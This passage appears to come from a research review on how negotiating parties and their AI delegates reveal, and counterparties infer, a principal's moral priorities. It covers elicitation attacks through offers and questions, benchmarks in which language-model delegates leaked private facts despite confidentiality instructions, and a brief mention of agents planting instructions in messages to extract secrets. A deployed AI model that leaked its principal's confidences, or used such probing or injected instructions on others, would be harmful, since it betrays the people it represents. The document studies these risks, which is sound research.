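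The supplier can learn more by offering two packages that it values equally. It loses nothing whichever one the delegate picks, and it can choose the pair so that the candidate types would pick different packages.

With a price gap of 60 cents a dozen, each cent is worth 0.01 by the supplier's weights, and providing free-range eggs loses it 0.1, the equivalent of 10 cents. It could therefore offer barn eggs, or free-range eggs for 10 cents more, and be equally satisfied with either choice. But the cooperative's choice would reveal little about its values, because the ethical type would pay up to a dollar extra for free-range eggs and the thrifty type up to 20 cents, so both would usually take them. Under the softmax rule, they would do so with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.62, and a free-range choice would raise the supplier's belief in the ethical type only from 50% to 59%.

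A gap of 60 cents is a much better test because it lies between 20 cents and a dollar. The two-type calculation used this gap, but there the supplier cared which option the cooperative chose, since free-range eggs at the high price were worth 0.9 to it and barn eggs at the low price only 0.4. The supplier can make up the difference with a term that matters to it but not to the cooperative. Suppose a two-year contract would add 0.5 to the supplier's score compared with a one-year contract, and the members do not mind either way. The supplier can then offer free-range eggs at the high price for one year or barn eggs at the low price for two. Each package is worth 0.9 to it, and a single free-range choice raises its belief to 86%. With the 10-cent test, it would need five such choices in a row to reach that level.

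This looks to the cooperative's delegate like an ordinary choice between two contracts. Even a delegate that suspects an attack will find it hard to resist, because answering honestly also gets the members the eggs they want.

Counterparties can probe for financial limits in a similar way. In one method from the survey, the seller tries different prices until it can estimate how likely a buyer is to accept each one, then picks the most profitable. Baarslag and colleagues note that this does not carry over directly to deals with several issues. The seller already knows that the buyer wants to pay less, but when a deal covers several issues, it also has to work out which combinations the buyer would prefer. A seller searching for moral priorities therefore needs some idea of what they might be. A supplier that has dealt with many food cooperatives could probably draw up a good list of possibilities.

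### Inferring concern for other people

An observer may also try to estimate how much a principal cares about the other side, which is the weight λ in *U* = *V* + λ*S*. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2026) studied how people estimate such a weight. Their participants played *dictator games*, in which one person chooses between two ways of allocating points and the other has no say. Nobody can haggle or retaliate within a round, so the choices are much clearer evidence of how much a player cares about the other than bids in a negotiation are.

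Even so, several motives can lead to the same choice. Someone who gives up points to help a poorer player may be generous, or may just dislike being ahead. In simplified form, the value of an allocation to the chooser is

*U* = *s* × own + *a* × other − *e* × max(other − own, 0) − *g* × max(own − other, 0),

where "own" and "other" are the two players' points. The weight *s* stands for self-interest, *a* for altruism, *e* for envy, meaning dislike of being behind, and *g* for guilt, meaning dislike of being ahead. Despite its name, guilt in this sense does not require the chooser to have done anything wrong.

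In the first experiment, 83 students watched four computer-controlled players and predicted their choices. One player was programmed to maximize both players' combined points, one to maximize its own points, one to beat the other player and one to lose points. A single choice was rarely enough to tell them apart. When an option gave the chooser 4 more points and the other player 2 more, the first three all took it. A student could tell the first from the second only by seeing a choice such as whether to give up 2 points so that the other player could gain 4.

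Stanley and colleagues then checked which models best matched the students' predictions, using an error score where lower is better. A Bayesian model that placed each player on a continuous scale of self-interest and altruism scored 5,811. A model that was never updated with new choices scored 10,684, and one that used only the latest choice scored 12,058. The researchers also tried more than 15,000 models that sorted players into a few types, and the best of these scored about 8,470. People apparently place others on a continuous scale rather than sorting them into types like "ethical" and "thrifty", at least when they have plenty of clear evidence. Stanley and colleagues suggest that simple types might work better when information is scarce, as it often is in a negotiation.

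In the second experiment, 73 students played one another in small groups, taking turns choosing and predicting. The points for each option varied at random from 1 to 5. The researchers compared 526 formulas for the choosers' preferences. The best one had the four weights above and three exponents, which let large differences in points count for proportionally more or less than small ones.

| Weight | Choosers' average | Predictors' average expectation at the start |
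|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Altruism | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Envy | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Guilt | 0.26 | −0.04 |

The predictors correctly ranked self-interest first, but they expected envy to be stronger than guilt, and guilt was stronger. Stanley and colleagues interpret this guilt as conditional altruism, a willingness to help people who are worse off. An observer could easily confuse it with unconditional generosity. If the cooperative pays a struggling farm more than it has to, the farm may conclude that the members will always be generous, and be disappointed when they bargain harder after a good year.

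The study found that people valued their own points an average of about nine times as much as a stranger's. This figure comes from only 30 people, because the researchers excluded anyone with a negative weight on either player's points. It is also an average of ratios, so a few people with almost no altruism can raise it substantially. Among the same 30 people, self-interest made up an average of about 75% of their combined weights, which is closer to three to one. A third of all the choosers had a negative weight on the other player's points, although some of them may have been punishing people they expected to meet again.

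Estimates for individuals were less reliable than the averages. When the researchers simulated choosers with known weights and gave each one 60 games, the correlation between the true and estimated weights was 0.86 for altruism and 0.83 for self-interest, but only 0.71 for envy and 0.60 for guilt. Few contract negotiations offer that many clear-cut choices. The students were also playing for points and received course credit, so their weights may not apply to people spending their own money. The method should carry over to a principal that cares how its counterparty fares, and in principle to one that cares about hens, as long as the bids vary the hens' welfare independently of the other terms, but a strict religious rule would need a different formula.

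### What bids cannot settle

All these methods assume that a party's bids reflect what it wants, but a shrewd negotiator may bid for other reasons. A thrifty buyer could pretend to care about hens so that it can later "give up" free-range eggs in return for a lower price. Suppose half of all thrifty buyers do this, and choose exactly as the ethical type would. In the two-type calculation, the first free-range choice now raises the supplier's belief in the ethical type to 63% instead of 86%, and the second to 66% instead of 97%. However many times the delegate picks free-range eggs, the belief never goes above 67%, because sincere buyers and pretenders make the same choices. Statements can also be insincere, and Konishi and colleagues assume that the parties' statements are broadly truthful. Some delegates also deliberately make their bids harder to interpret. ChargingBoul, for example, picks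 its bids at random from packages with similar scores, partly to make its strategy harder to detect.

Even sincere bids can fit many different weights. A buyer with weights of 0.9 on hens, 0.06 on price and 0.04 on delivery could make the same four bids as the cooperative in the same order, since both rank the packages with free-range hens the same way. The supplier can tell that the hens come first, but not whether they are worth a dollar a dozen to the members or many times that. Hindriks and Tykhonov note more generally that when several sets of weights predict nearly the same values for a series of bids, only further evidence can separate them.

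Sometimes further evidence does not help either. Stanley and colleagues show that in a simple formula with one weight for each player's points, adding a weight *k* on the difference between them changes nothing that an observer could detect:

*s* × own + *a* × other − *k* × (own − other) = (*s* − *k*) × own + (*a* + *k*) × other.

A person who dislikes a gap between the two payoffs makes the same choices as someone who is a little less selfish and a little more generous. Separate weights for being ahead and being behind solve this problem, but the observer still has to pick the right formula. When Stanley and colleagues allowed two formulas instead of one, 37 of the 73 students were fitted better by a formula that measured each payoff as a gain or loss from the midpoint of 3 points than by the formula that fitted best overall.

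A strict limit can look like a very high weight. Under the softmax rule with *τ* = 0.2, the buyer with a weight of 0.9 on hens picks free-range eggs at the high price over barn eggs at the low price with probability 0.985, while a buyer that refuses barn eggs on principle always does. The supplier would have to see 47 free-range choices in a row before the odds of a strict limit doubled. It could test for one with a better offer on barn eggs, but free-range eggs are worth an extra $9 a dozen to the buyer with the 0.9 weight, so the discount would have to be larger than the price of the eggs. If the delegate ever accepted barn eggs, the supplier could rule out a strict limit, but it can never confirm one from refusals alone. This matters most for protected values, since their holders may take offense at the offers that would test them.

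The most dangerous mistake is to be confident but wrong about how the other side concedes. Suppose the cooperative's delegate asks for free-range eggs at the high price with daily delivery, a package worth 0.7 to the ethical type and 0.4 to the thrifty type. The delegate is still aiming for 0.7, but the supplier assumes that any buyer will have come down to about 0.4 by this round. In the formula of Hindriks and Tykhonov with *σ* = 0.1, the bid then looks like a thrifty buyer's, and the supplier's belief in the thrifty type rises from 50% to 99%. With *σ* = 0.3, which allows for more doubt about the delegate's strategy, it rises only to 62%. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn against setting *σ* too low for this reason. Baarslag and colleagues conclude that several methods of estimating weights from concessions are unsuitable for unknown opponents in unfamiliar settings, because they depend on good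 prior knowledge of the setting or the opponent's strategy.

Later choices can correct the mistake, but slowly. If the supplier started out 99% confident that the cooperative was thrifty, it would have to see the cooperative's delegate choose expensive free-range eggs over cheap barn eggs three times before it thought the cooperative was more likely to be ethical than thrifty. By then, the supplier might already have signed a contract with someone else.

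## How an agent's words reveal what a principal values

A supplier may need several rounds of bids to work out that a customer cares about hens, but a single message can reveal it. Delegates built on language models write many messages, which could reveal the cooperative's priority in three ways. The delegate might state it ("our members voted to buy only free-range eggs") or hint at it ("several of our members keep hens themselves"). Or it might only ask how long the birds spend outdoors and whether the farm trims their beaks, which a buyer that cared about hens would want to know.

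The statement is disclosure, while the questions and most hints are leakage. Hints can be hard to spot in a message log, and a delegate's manner over a whole conversation may reveal what its principal values even if every sentence looks harmless.

### Statements and hints

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) tests how often agents reveal private facts that bear on the deal they are negotiating. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted 200 scenarios with three to seven parties each, and human annotators revised them. In one scenario, seven officials must agree on a plan before a hurricane arrives. The governor knows that the state's emergency fund, officially worth $20 million, is almost empty, so the governor's agent has to keep the state's contribution below about $2 million without explaining why.

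The agents had up to ten rounds to send messages, privately or to the group, and make proposals. In one version of the test, their instructions listed the facts they had to keep private and the penalty for revealing them. In the other, they received the same facts but had to judge for themselves which were private.

GPT-5 then read each transcript, judged whether a reader could infer each private fact, and graded the leakage as none, partial or full. Full meant the agent stated the fact outright, and partial covered incomplete statements and harmful hints. In one example, a chairman supports funding a solar project because of an expected personal donation. The leakage counted as partial if the chairman's agent wrote that the project's success "would really help my financial and career trajectory".

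The table shows the percentage of private facts that each model's agents revealed.

| Model | Partial, no privacy instruction | Full, no privacy instruction | Partial, with instruction | Full, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 25.2 | 10.5 | 21.5 | 10.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.0 | 11.5 | 22.0 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.0 | 11.0 | 40.5 | 10.2 |
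| GPT-4 | 48.8 | 12.6 | 48.0 | 8.0 |

Even with explicit instructions not to reveal private facts, the agents revealed between 25% (GPT-5) and 56% (GPT-4) of them, counting both outright statements and partial leakage. The abstract of MAGPIE gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate with explicit instructions, but in the detailed results that is its rate without them. Partial leakage made up 68% to 86% of what the agents revealed despite their instructions. The instructions halved GPT-5's outright statements but reduced its partial leakage by only a fifth. A principal who checked the log only for outright statements would therefore miss most of the leakage.

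The rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary business, because Juneja and colleagues asked for secrets that were "very easy to spill" and designed each scenario so that the parties could solve it if they knew everything. Agents that met more of a scenario's requirements also tended to reveal more. The researchers ran each scenario only once, and GPT-5 graded its own conversations as well as the other models'.

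The published examples of secrets mostly concern money, careers and politics, but one also shows how an agent's words can mislead an observer about a moral priority. In talks over a power line, the agent for an environmental group objects that the direct route would harm wetlands. The group's secret is that one of its donors competes with the company proposing the route. Someone who read only the messages would attribute the objection to concern for wetlands, but the motive might have been partly or wholly commercial.

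All five models in the table now have successors, and the newer results come from models that anyone can download, not the leading commercial ones. Each delegate in Liu's scenarios had a price limit and about five sensitive facts, such as a diagnosis or a license number. Depending on the model, delegates revealed sensitive facts or documents in 3% to 33% of episodes. Across the 17 models, those that stated the price limit more often also tended to reveal sensitive facts more often, with a correlation of about 0.67. Gemma-4-E2B, a small model from Google, was an exception; it stated the limit in 32% of episodes but revealed sensitive information in only 3%. A model that reveals its price limit will probably reveal other secrets too, but testing for one cannot replace testing for the other, and neither test measures whether a model reveals its principal's moral convictions.

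*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,410 pairings of agents and tasks, such as negotiating with a landlord or writing to an employer. Each agent had an average of 147 facts about an invented person. The researchers judged the agents' messages by *contextual integrity*, the principle that information should be passed on only in ways that fit the setting where it was first shared. For example, it is appropriate to tell a doctor about an illness, but usually not a loan officer.

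Some models revealed more in longer conversations. With no privacy instruction, Qwen3-4B-Thinking stated about 1.6% of the facts it should have withheld when it had one turn and 4.9% when it had six. An instruction to respect contextual integrity lowered the six-turn rate to 2.8%. A larger model from the same family stayed at about 2.4% regardless of conversation length. An instruction that stressed completing the task raised the rate by 39% on average across the models, even though it also prohibited sharing anything private.

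These percentages are lower than MAGPIE's, but they are shares of a much longer list of facts, most of which were irrelevant to the task. Sharma and colleagues also graded more strictly. For these figures, they counted a fact as revealed only if the agent had explicitly stated every part of it, so a delegate's mention of its members' own hens would not have counted.

### Shopping in character

An agent that never mentions a private fact may still write and shop like the person it represents. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had AI agents buy wireless headphones for invented consumers. Half of the agents received a short profile of the consumer and no budget. One profile described a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters", and another described an audiophile who had spent thousands of dollars on a home stereo. The other agents received only a maximum budget and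 were told to keep it strictly confidential and steer any question about it back to the headphones.

Alavi and Nozari used six target levels: $50, $100, $150, $200, $300 and $500. The target for buyers with a secret budget was the budget itself. For buyers with a profile, it was the most the researchers thought such a consumer would pay, and the buyer never saw that figure. The researchers ran 60 trials at each level for each kind of instruction, 720 conversations in all.

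The seller was another AI agent, with five pairs of headphones priced from about $50 to $400. It could offer a discount of up to 10% and was told not to ask about budgets unless the buyer mentioned them first. After at most four exchanges, a separate agent read the transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay. It saw any prices mentioned in the conversation, but not the seller's catalog or the target.

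The table gives the average estimates. It includes two variations on the profiles, one in which the reader saw transcripts without personal details and one in which the profiles contained no words about money.

| Target | Profile | Profile, personal details removed from transcript | Profile without money words | Secret budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $142 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $130 | $155 |
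| $150 | $163 | $173 | $171 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $215 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $236 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $520 | $222 |
| Slope | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.21 |

The slope is the average amount by which the estimate rises when the target rises by one dollar. It was $1.00 for buyers with profiles but only 21 cents for buyers with secret budgets, so a buyer with a secret budget of $500 looked much like one with $200. Even with a slope of 1.00, the estimates for buyers with profiles missed the target by $48 on average, and 58% of them were within 25% of it.

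Some of the buyers repeated their profiles. In one published transcript, the student's agent introduces itself as a grad student and asks for something that "won't drain my wallet". To see how much the estimates depended on such remarks, Alavi and Nozari had another agent remove references to the consumer's job, education, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the 360 transcripts of buyers with profiles. It left in the questions about features, the reactions to prices, the comparisons and the final decisions. The slope fell only to 0.93. To explain its estimates, the reader now cited how the student's agent agonized over a $40 price difference, or the audiophile's technical questions and lack of objection to a $399.99 pair.

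Alavi and Nozari call this *role coherence*. When a language model represents a character, its questions, judgments and choices fit that character. The student's agent expresses concern about $40 because a student on a tight budget would. In this respect the agent does its job well, since the consumer supplied the profile so that the agent would shop as they would.

Alavi and Nozari argue that a confidentiality instruction cannot stop the leakage. Such an instruction bars the delegate from writing a particular thing, such as a budget, but a profile contains no figure to hide. A pattern in everything the delegate does to shop well gives the consumer away. Removing the obvious phrases afterward made little difference. They conclude that any remedy has to change how people delegate, for example by having an intermediary turn the profile into a generic request.

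### Doubts about the headphone experiment

The experiment did not test this claim directly, because no buyer received both a profile and an instruction to keep it private. The buyers with budgets had a number instead of a description, but they were also told to be discreet, so some of the gap between 1.00 and 0.21 could be due to that instruction.

Editing a finished transcript is also different from telling an agent in advance to shop like an average customer. An agent told to do this might hide the student's profile fairly well, but it would probably ask fewer of the questions that matter to a student and choose worse headphones. The argument is more convincing as the claim that an instruction can hide a profile only by making the profile less useful.

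The edited transcripts still contained many clues. In one, the buyer opened by asking for something "reasonably priced." The transcripts also included price comparisons and purchase decisions, which an observer could learn from much as it learns from bids. So the slope of 0.93 shows that a reader does not need the consumer's life story, but it does not separate the effect of the delegate's language from that of its choices.

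The result for profiles without money words is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on the top level, $500, where the new profile described a retired recording engineer with a tube amplifier and a collection of master tapes. Without that level, the average estimates give a slope of only 0.45, compared with 0.37 for secret budgets. The original profiles do not have this problem, since their slope without the $500 level is 1.23, or 1.15 when the reader sees the edited transcripts.

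A more basic problem is that the study involved no real consumers. The targets were labels that Alavi and Nozari attached to invented people, and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer, the seller, the reader and the editor. The same model therefore wrote as a graduate student and had to recognize one. The writer and reader could agree because they shared a stereotype, even if it was wrong about how much students spend on headphones.

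Other profiles for the same target show that the labels were imprecise. At the $300 level, the average estimate was $386 for a music enthusiast, $290 for an investment analyst and $480 for an audio engineer. Across all six levels, though, the slope stayed close to 1.00 when Alavi and Nozari varied the profiles and reworded the instructions. They did not try other models, but argued from theories of language models as role-players that any model trained on dialogue should behave the same way, which is a reasonable prediction and easy to check.

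In a real market, the counterparty might well use the same model as the delegate. Shared stereotypes would then help the counterparty predict what the delegate will do, but could mislead it about the principal. For example, a student with wealthy parents could look poor in every transcript.

Even the secret budgets were partly revealed, since their slope was above zero. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when nine models bargained over real products, including cars and houses. The buyers had instructions to get the lowest possible price and not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but those with high budgets still settled more readily and got smaller discounts. Part of the difference arises because a buyer with little money can only agree to low prices. But the result also suggests that the size of a confidential budget affects how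 a delegate behaves.

### Profiles that mention faith or animal welfare

None of the headphone profiles mentioned religion or a concern for animals, so any conclusion about moral priorities is an inference. The mechanism probably applies to them too, because it requires only that the delegate act on what it knows about its principal. The leakage could be greater when a conviction bears directly on the purchase. A delegate buying food for someone who keeps kosher has to ask about certification, which few other customers would do. That question could reveal more about the principal than hesitating over $40, which many kinds of people do.

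A careful agent would have little reason to reveal a conviction that has nothing to do with the purchase. But the student's agent volunteered that the headphones were for studying in the library. An agent shopping for a devout Muslim might likewise mention that they were for listening to recitations of the Quran.

A delegate given a number instead of a description may still reveal what its principal values, even though the slope for secret budgets is low. A budget may not affect what a delegate does until prices come close to it, but a weight of 0.5 on hen welfare affects how the delegate compares almost any two packages. If the cooperative's mandate gave only the weight and not the members' reasons, the delegate might not ask about beak trimming. It would still turn down most packages with barn eggs, and the supplier could learn from those refusals that the members care about hen welfare.

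An observer will probably find it easier to tell what kind of conviction a principal has than how strict it is. Willingness to pay can be measured on a single scale, using the prices in the conversation, but faith has no similar scale. A question about kosher certification suggests a religion, but does not show whether the principal would eat in a restaurant that lacks it. The delegate may not have this information either. If its profile says only "observant", it has to rely on its own assumptions about observant people, and may refuse things that its principal would accept. The counterparty would then get a clear but exaggerated impression of the principal's strictness.

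Tone might give some idea of how strongly a party feels. In *MIND* (Do, Yoon and Jung, 2026), groups of agents planned a trip. Each agent's preferences were rated from 1 to 10 for importance, and the agent adjusted its tone between warmth and toughness according to the rating. The other agents guessed the rating from the tone and the arguments. Of 359 guesses, 90.2% were within two points of the true rating, and the correlation between guesses and true ratings was 0.69.

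This shows that a model can read such a signal when another model sends it deliberately. The 90.2% figure also makes the method look better than it is, because Do and colleagues chose groups that disagreed about several preferences rated from 6 to 8, and anyone who always guessed 7 would be within one point on those. An ordinary delegate may be equally polite or equally forceful about everything, and its tone would then reveal little about how much its principal cares about the hens.

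### Learning priorities by asking

A counterparty can try to infer a principal's priorities from what a delegate says, even if the delegate never accidentally discloses them. Researchers were already predicting priorities from conversation before companies offered language models as delegates. *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation* (Chawla, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) used conversations in which two people played campsite neighbors dividing packages of food, water and firewood. Each player had a private ranking of the three, and a program tried to predict the other player's ranking from the conversation.

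Players sometimes stated their preferences, as in "we need water", and sometimes implied them, as in "we like to go on runs". A request for two packages of food and one of water was also a clue. The program gave each issue a score between 0 and 1 and learned from pairs of issues whose true order was known. For each pair, the training penalty was

max(0, 0.3 − (*s*₁ − *s*₂)),

where *s*₁ is the score of the issue that mattered more to the player and *s*₂ the score of the other. The penalty disappears only when the more important issue scores at least 0.3 higher, so the program learned to keep the scores well apart.

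After five messages from the other player, the best version of the program got the whole ranking right in about 64% of cases, compared with 16% for random guessing. It identified the top priority in about 83% of cases. On a sample of 100 conversations, a human expert got the whole ranking right 75% of the time and the program 66%.

Some of the program's mistakes came from long messages in which a player revealed a preference indirectly. Others came when players gave up something they wanted out of sympathy for their neighbor, which the program could mistake for a lack of interest. A supplier's agent could make the same mistake about a principal who concedes out of kindness. But the researchers had assigned the rankings at random and asked players to think of personal reasons for them, so the experiment did not involve real convictions.

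Players often talked mainly about their top priority, so the program had to guess the rest of their ranking. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a negotiating agent could steer the conversation toward the full ranking. This would help both sides find a good deal, but an elicitation attack through questions would work the same way. The supplier's agent might ask whether daily delivery or how the hens live matters more to the members, then follow up on whatever the delegate seemed keen to discuss. As with offers, the best questions are ones that different types of customer would answer differently.

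Delegates vary widely in how well they resist questions. In some of Liu's scenarios, the counterparty invented a reason to ask for a sensitive fact it did not need, or probed for the principal's limit. The models disclosed the information in 2% to 56% of these episodes. One counterparty asked for the last four digits of a customer's Social Security number "for security", and the delegate gave them. Even so, delegates breached a duty to their principal only 4 percentage points more often than in the same situations with a cooperative counterparty, probably because many delegates disclosed information without being asked.

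Sharma and colleagues found something similar in conversations where neither side was trying to extract secrets. Changing the receiving model barely affected how much the sender revealed, with averages between 2.3% and 2.6%.

Some counterparties use a cruder method than questions, planting instructions in their messages to try to extract private information. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes agents trying this in a competition with 180,098 negotiations.

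Most questions in a negotiation are innocent, though. In the same competition, agents whose designers told them to be warm asked more questions, and agents that asked more questions were more likely to reach a deal. A delegate that treated every question as an attack would lose some of those deals. If it answered everything about price and delivery and declined only to discuss the hens, the supplier could guess why. To keep its refusals from revealing the priority, it would also have to decline some questions it would gladly have answered. The only other way to hide the priority is to answer falsely, which raises its own ethical problems.

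## What the principal gains and loses by disclosure

A principal may get a worse deal by successfully hiding a moral priority. Suppose the cooperative's delegate never mentions the hens, and the supplier assumes that this customer, like most, cares mainly about price. The supplier gives way on price and delivery, and the two sides are about to sign a contract for barn eggs at the low price with daily delivery. That contract would score 0.5 for the cooperative and only 0.1 for the supplier.

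If the delegate now reveals that hen welfare matters more to the members than price, the two sides can trade one for the other. The supplier loses 0.1 by providing free-range eggs and gains 0.6 from the high price. The cooperative loses 0.3 on price and gains 0.5 on hen welfare, so both sides are better off.

But suppose the supplier also knows the cooperative's exact weights and its no-deal value of 0.4, and can make a final offer that the delegate must accept or reject. Free-range hens alone are worth 0.5 to the cooperative, so the supplier doesn't need to offer daily delivery too. It offers free-range hens with weekly delivery, and the delegate should accept.

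| What the supplier knows | Package | Cooperative | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the hens | low price, barn, daily | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Hen welfare matters most | high price, free-range, daily | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Exact weights and no-deal value | high price, free-range, weekly | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The cooperative ends up no better off, and the supplier keeps the whole benefit of the swap. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, distinguish value discovery, in which information can help agents find a better deal, from value capture, in which the same information can help one of them take most of the benefit. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, point out that both sides share the gains from disclosure while only the discloser risks exploitation. Each side therefore holds back, even if both would prefer the deal they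 could reach by being open.

### Order, strength and the no-deal value

The delegate could reveal the order of the cooperative's priorities (hens, then price, then delivery), their strength (the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), or the no-deal value. The supplier can use the order to identify which concession the members would like most, the strength to judge how much it can ask for in return, and the no-deal value to work out when it can stop conceding.

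The order is enough to find the swap. If each side gives up one issue and wins another, both gain when

*w*(hens) > *w*(price) for the cooperative and *w*(price) > *w*(hens) for the supplier.

Neither side has to know how strong the other's preferences are, because each issue has only two options. If the parties could set any price, the supplier would need some idea of that strength to know whether the members would rather pay an extra 80 cents for free-range eggs or buy barn eggs without the surcharge.

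Strength is less dangerous to reveal if the no-deal value stays private. A supplier that knows only the weights can work out that free-range hens alone are worth 0.5 to the cooperative, but not whether another farm has offered something better. Suppose it is sure that the cooperative would accept free-range eggs at the high price with daily delivery, which would give the supplier 0.6. Weekly delivery would give it 0.9 if the cooperative accepted and 0.05 if the talks failed. With *p* as the chance of acceptance, it should take the risk only if

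0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) > 0.6,

which means that *p* has to be above about 65%.

The no-deal value is the most dangerous of the three to disclose, because a supplier who knows it can learn almost as much from the order of priorities as from the exact weights. If hen welfare comes first among three issues, its weight must be at least a third. If the supplier considers every set of weights with that order equally likely, there is a 96% chance that the hens alone are worth more to the cooperative than its no-deal value of 0.4. The supplier can then drop daily delivery with little risk of losing the deal.

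### When revealing the order is costly

The cooperative could safely reveal just the order of its priorities if the supplier would otherwise insist on barn eggs. But revealing it can lead to worse terms if the supplier doesn't know what the cooperative wants most and is being generous to secure a deal.

Suppose the supplier will make a single final offer. It knows which option the cooperative prefers on each issue, but it considers all sets of weights equally likely, and likewise all no-deal values from 0 to 1. The chance that the cooperative accepts a package then equals the score the supplier expects the cooperative to give it. The supplier's two best offers both have free-range eggs at the high price.

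| Delivery | Supplier's score if accepted | Chance of acceptance, order unknown | Supplier's expected score | Chance of acceptance, order known | Supplier's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.6 | 67% | 0.42 | 72% | 0.45 |
| Weekly | 0.9 | 33% | 0.33 | 61% | 0.57 |

A supplier that does not know the order of the cooperative's priorities offers daily delivery as a kind of insurance, and the cooperative scores 0.7. If the delegate honestly discloses that the hens come first, the supplier no longer needs that insurance, and the cooperative's score falls to 0.5. The delegate could avoid some of this loss if it could make a counteroffer or had a better alternative.

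Disclosure can also backfire when both sides want the same thing. Suppose the supplier was planning to move its hens outdoors anyway. If the delegate opens by saying that free-range eggs are its top priority, the supplier can pretend that providing them would be a painful concession and demand the high price in return. *The first-mover disadvantage* (2014) reports two experiments on such opening offers. Making the first offer usually helped because it pulled the final price toward the amount offered. But going first hurt when the offer revealed that the two sides wanted the same outcome on an issue. Self-interested negotiators were more likely to exploit this information than those who cared about the other side's result.

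The timing of a disclosure matters too. Yang and Nyarko describe a procurement experiment by Onderstal and Yang (2020) in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most and could recommend it. Only 42% of bidders did so before the auction, when competition could turn the information into a lower price, but 94% of winning suppliers did so afterward. The cooperative could also wait until the parties have fixed the low price, with barn eggs and daily delivery. Its delegate can then reveal that the hens matter more than delivery and propose free-range eggs delivered weekly. That package scores 0.8 for the cooperative and 0.3 for the supplier, which is better for both than the contract they were about to sign. The risk is that the supplier asks to reopen the price.

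### Why a vague statement may be more credible

The discussion so far assumes that the supplier believes whatever the delegate reveals, but a buyer who mainly wants a low price can falsely claim to care about hens, as well as bid as if they did. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver cannot verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such messages can convey when the two sides' interests partly diverge.

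Suppose the supplier has to decide how much outdoor space to give the hens, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *θ* measure how much the members care, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The supplier wants to choose an amount *a* that matches *θ*, while the members always want slightly more, *θ* + *b*. In the standard example, the payoffs are

supplier: −(*a* − *θ*)², cooperative: −(*a* − *θ* − *b*)².

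With *b* = 0.1, the supplier cannot rely on exact reports. If it believed them, a delegate whose members were at 0.5 would report 0.6. The supplier would learn to discount the reports, the delegate would exaggerate more, and soon the supplier could get no information from them.

A vaguer message can survive. Suppose the delegate says only whether *θ* is below or above a cutoff *x*. The supplier then chooses the middle of the range, *x*/2 or (1 + *x*)/2. The delegate has no reason to lie if members exactly at the cutoff like both amounts equally, which requires their ideal, *x* + *b*, to lie halfway between the two:

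*x* + *b* = (1 + 2*x*)/4, so *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

For *b* = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The delegate can credibly say "our members care a little" or "our members care a lot", and the supplier provides 0.15 or 0.65. A message with three or more levels would not be credible, and once *b* reaches 0.25, even the two-level message is worthless. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such vague messages can be credible, but confirmed the theorem. The model does not apply to evidence the supplier can check, such as a published purchasing policy or a record of past orders.

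A delegate may be more credible when it ranks its principal's priorities than when it says how strongly the principal holds each one. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) gives the example of a professor who wants every student to get a job. Employers have little reason to believe the professor's praise for any one student, but they may believe a ranking, because moving one student up means moving another down. Similarly, a delegate can call every issue vital but can rank only one first. The argument holds only if the speaker stands to gain a similar amount from each issue. For example, a salesperson who earns a larger commission on one product cannot credibly rank it first.

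Chakraborty and Harbaugh also show that a complete ranking of a very large number of independent issues reveals almost as much as the exact values. A counterparty who learns that an issue ranks first of three is still quite unsure how much it matters to the principal, but can estimate this fairly precisely for an issue at the 20th percentile of 1,000. A delegate that ranks every clause of a long contract may therefore reveal the strength of the principal's priorities without stating any weights.

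Credibility also depends on whether the parties bargain over all the issues together or one at a time. *Credible Comparisons in Multi-Issue Bargaining* concludes that a party can credibly say which issue matters more when the issues are bundled, even if the two sides want opposite things on every one, because a delegate that falsely put price above the hens would get a concession on the wrong issue. In the same model, the party responding to offers lies about which issue matters more when the issues are settled separately. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, found that good agreements in laboratory bargaining depended heavily on being able to make deals on bundles. However, *Informational loss in bundled bargaining* (2013) models legislators who bargain over an ideological issue and the division of benefits, and finds that information is lost when they negotiate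 both together. This model is closer to the cooperative's situation in one respect, since the legislators' private information concerns their ideology.

### Experiments with people

Negotiators often miss deals that would benefit both sides. Yang and Nyarko cite a meta-analysis of 32 studies in which negotiators who wanted the same outcome on an issue still failed to get it in about one in five agreements. Telling the other side about priorities is an obvious remedy, and the classic experiments generally support it. *Information exchange in negotiation* (Thompson, 1991) found that joint results improved even when only one member of a pair provided or sought information, and that those who provided it did not earn less than their opponents. *Tactical behavior and negotiation outcomes* (Weingart, Thompson and colleagues, 1990) also found that sharing information seemed to make agreements more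 efficient, while the amount a person disclosed did not affect their share of the gains.

*The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* (Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues, 1999), a later study that Thompson co-wrote, found in two experiments, however, that revealing one's preferences hurt one's own results. Experienced negotiators did much better than naive ones, especially when there was little to gain by trading across issues and the incentives were large.

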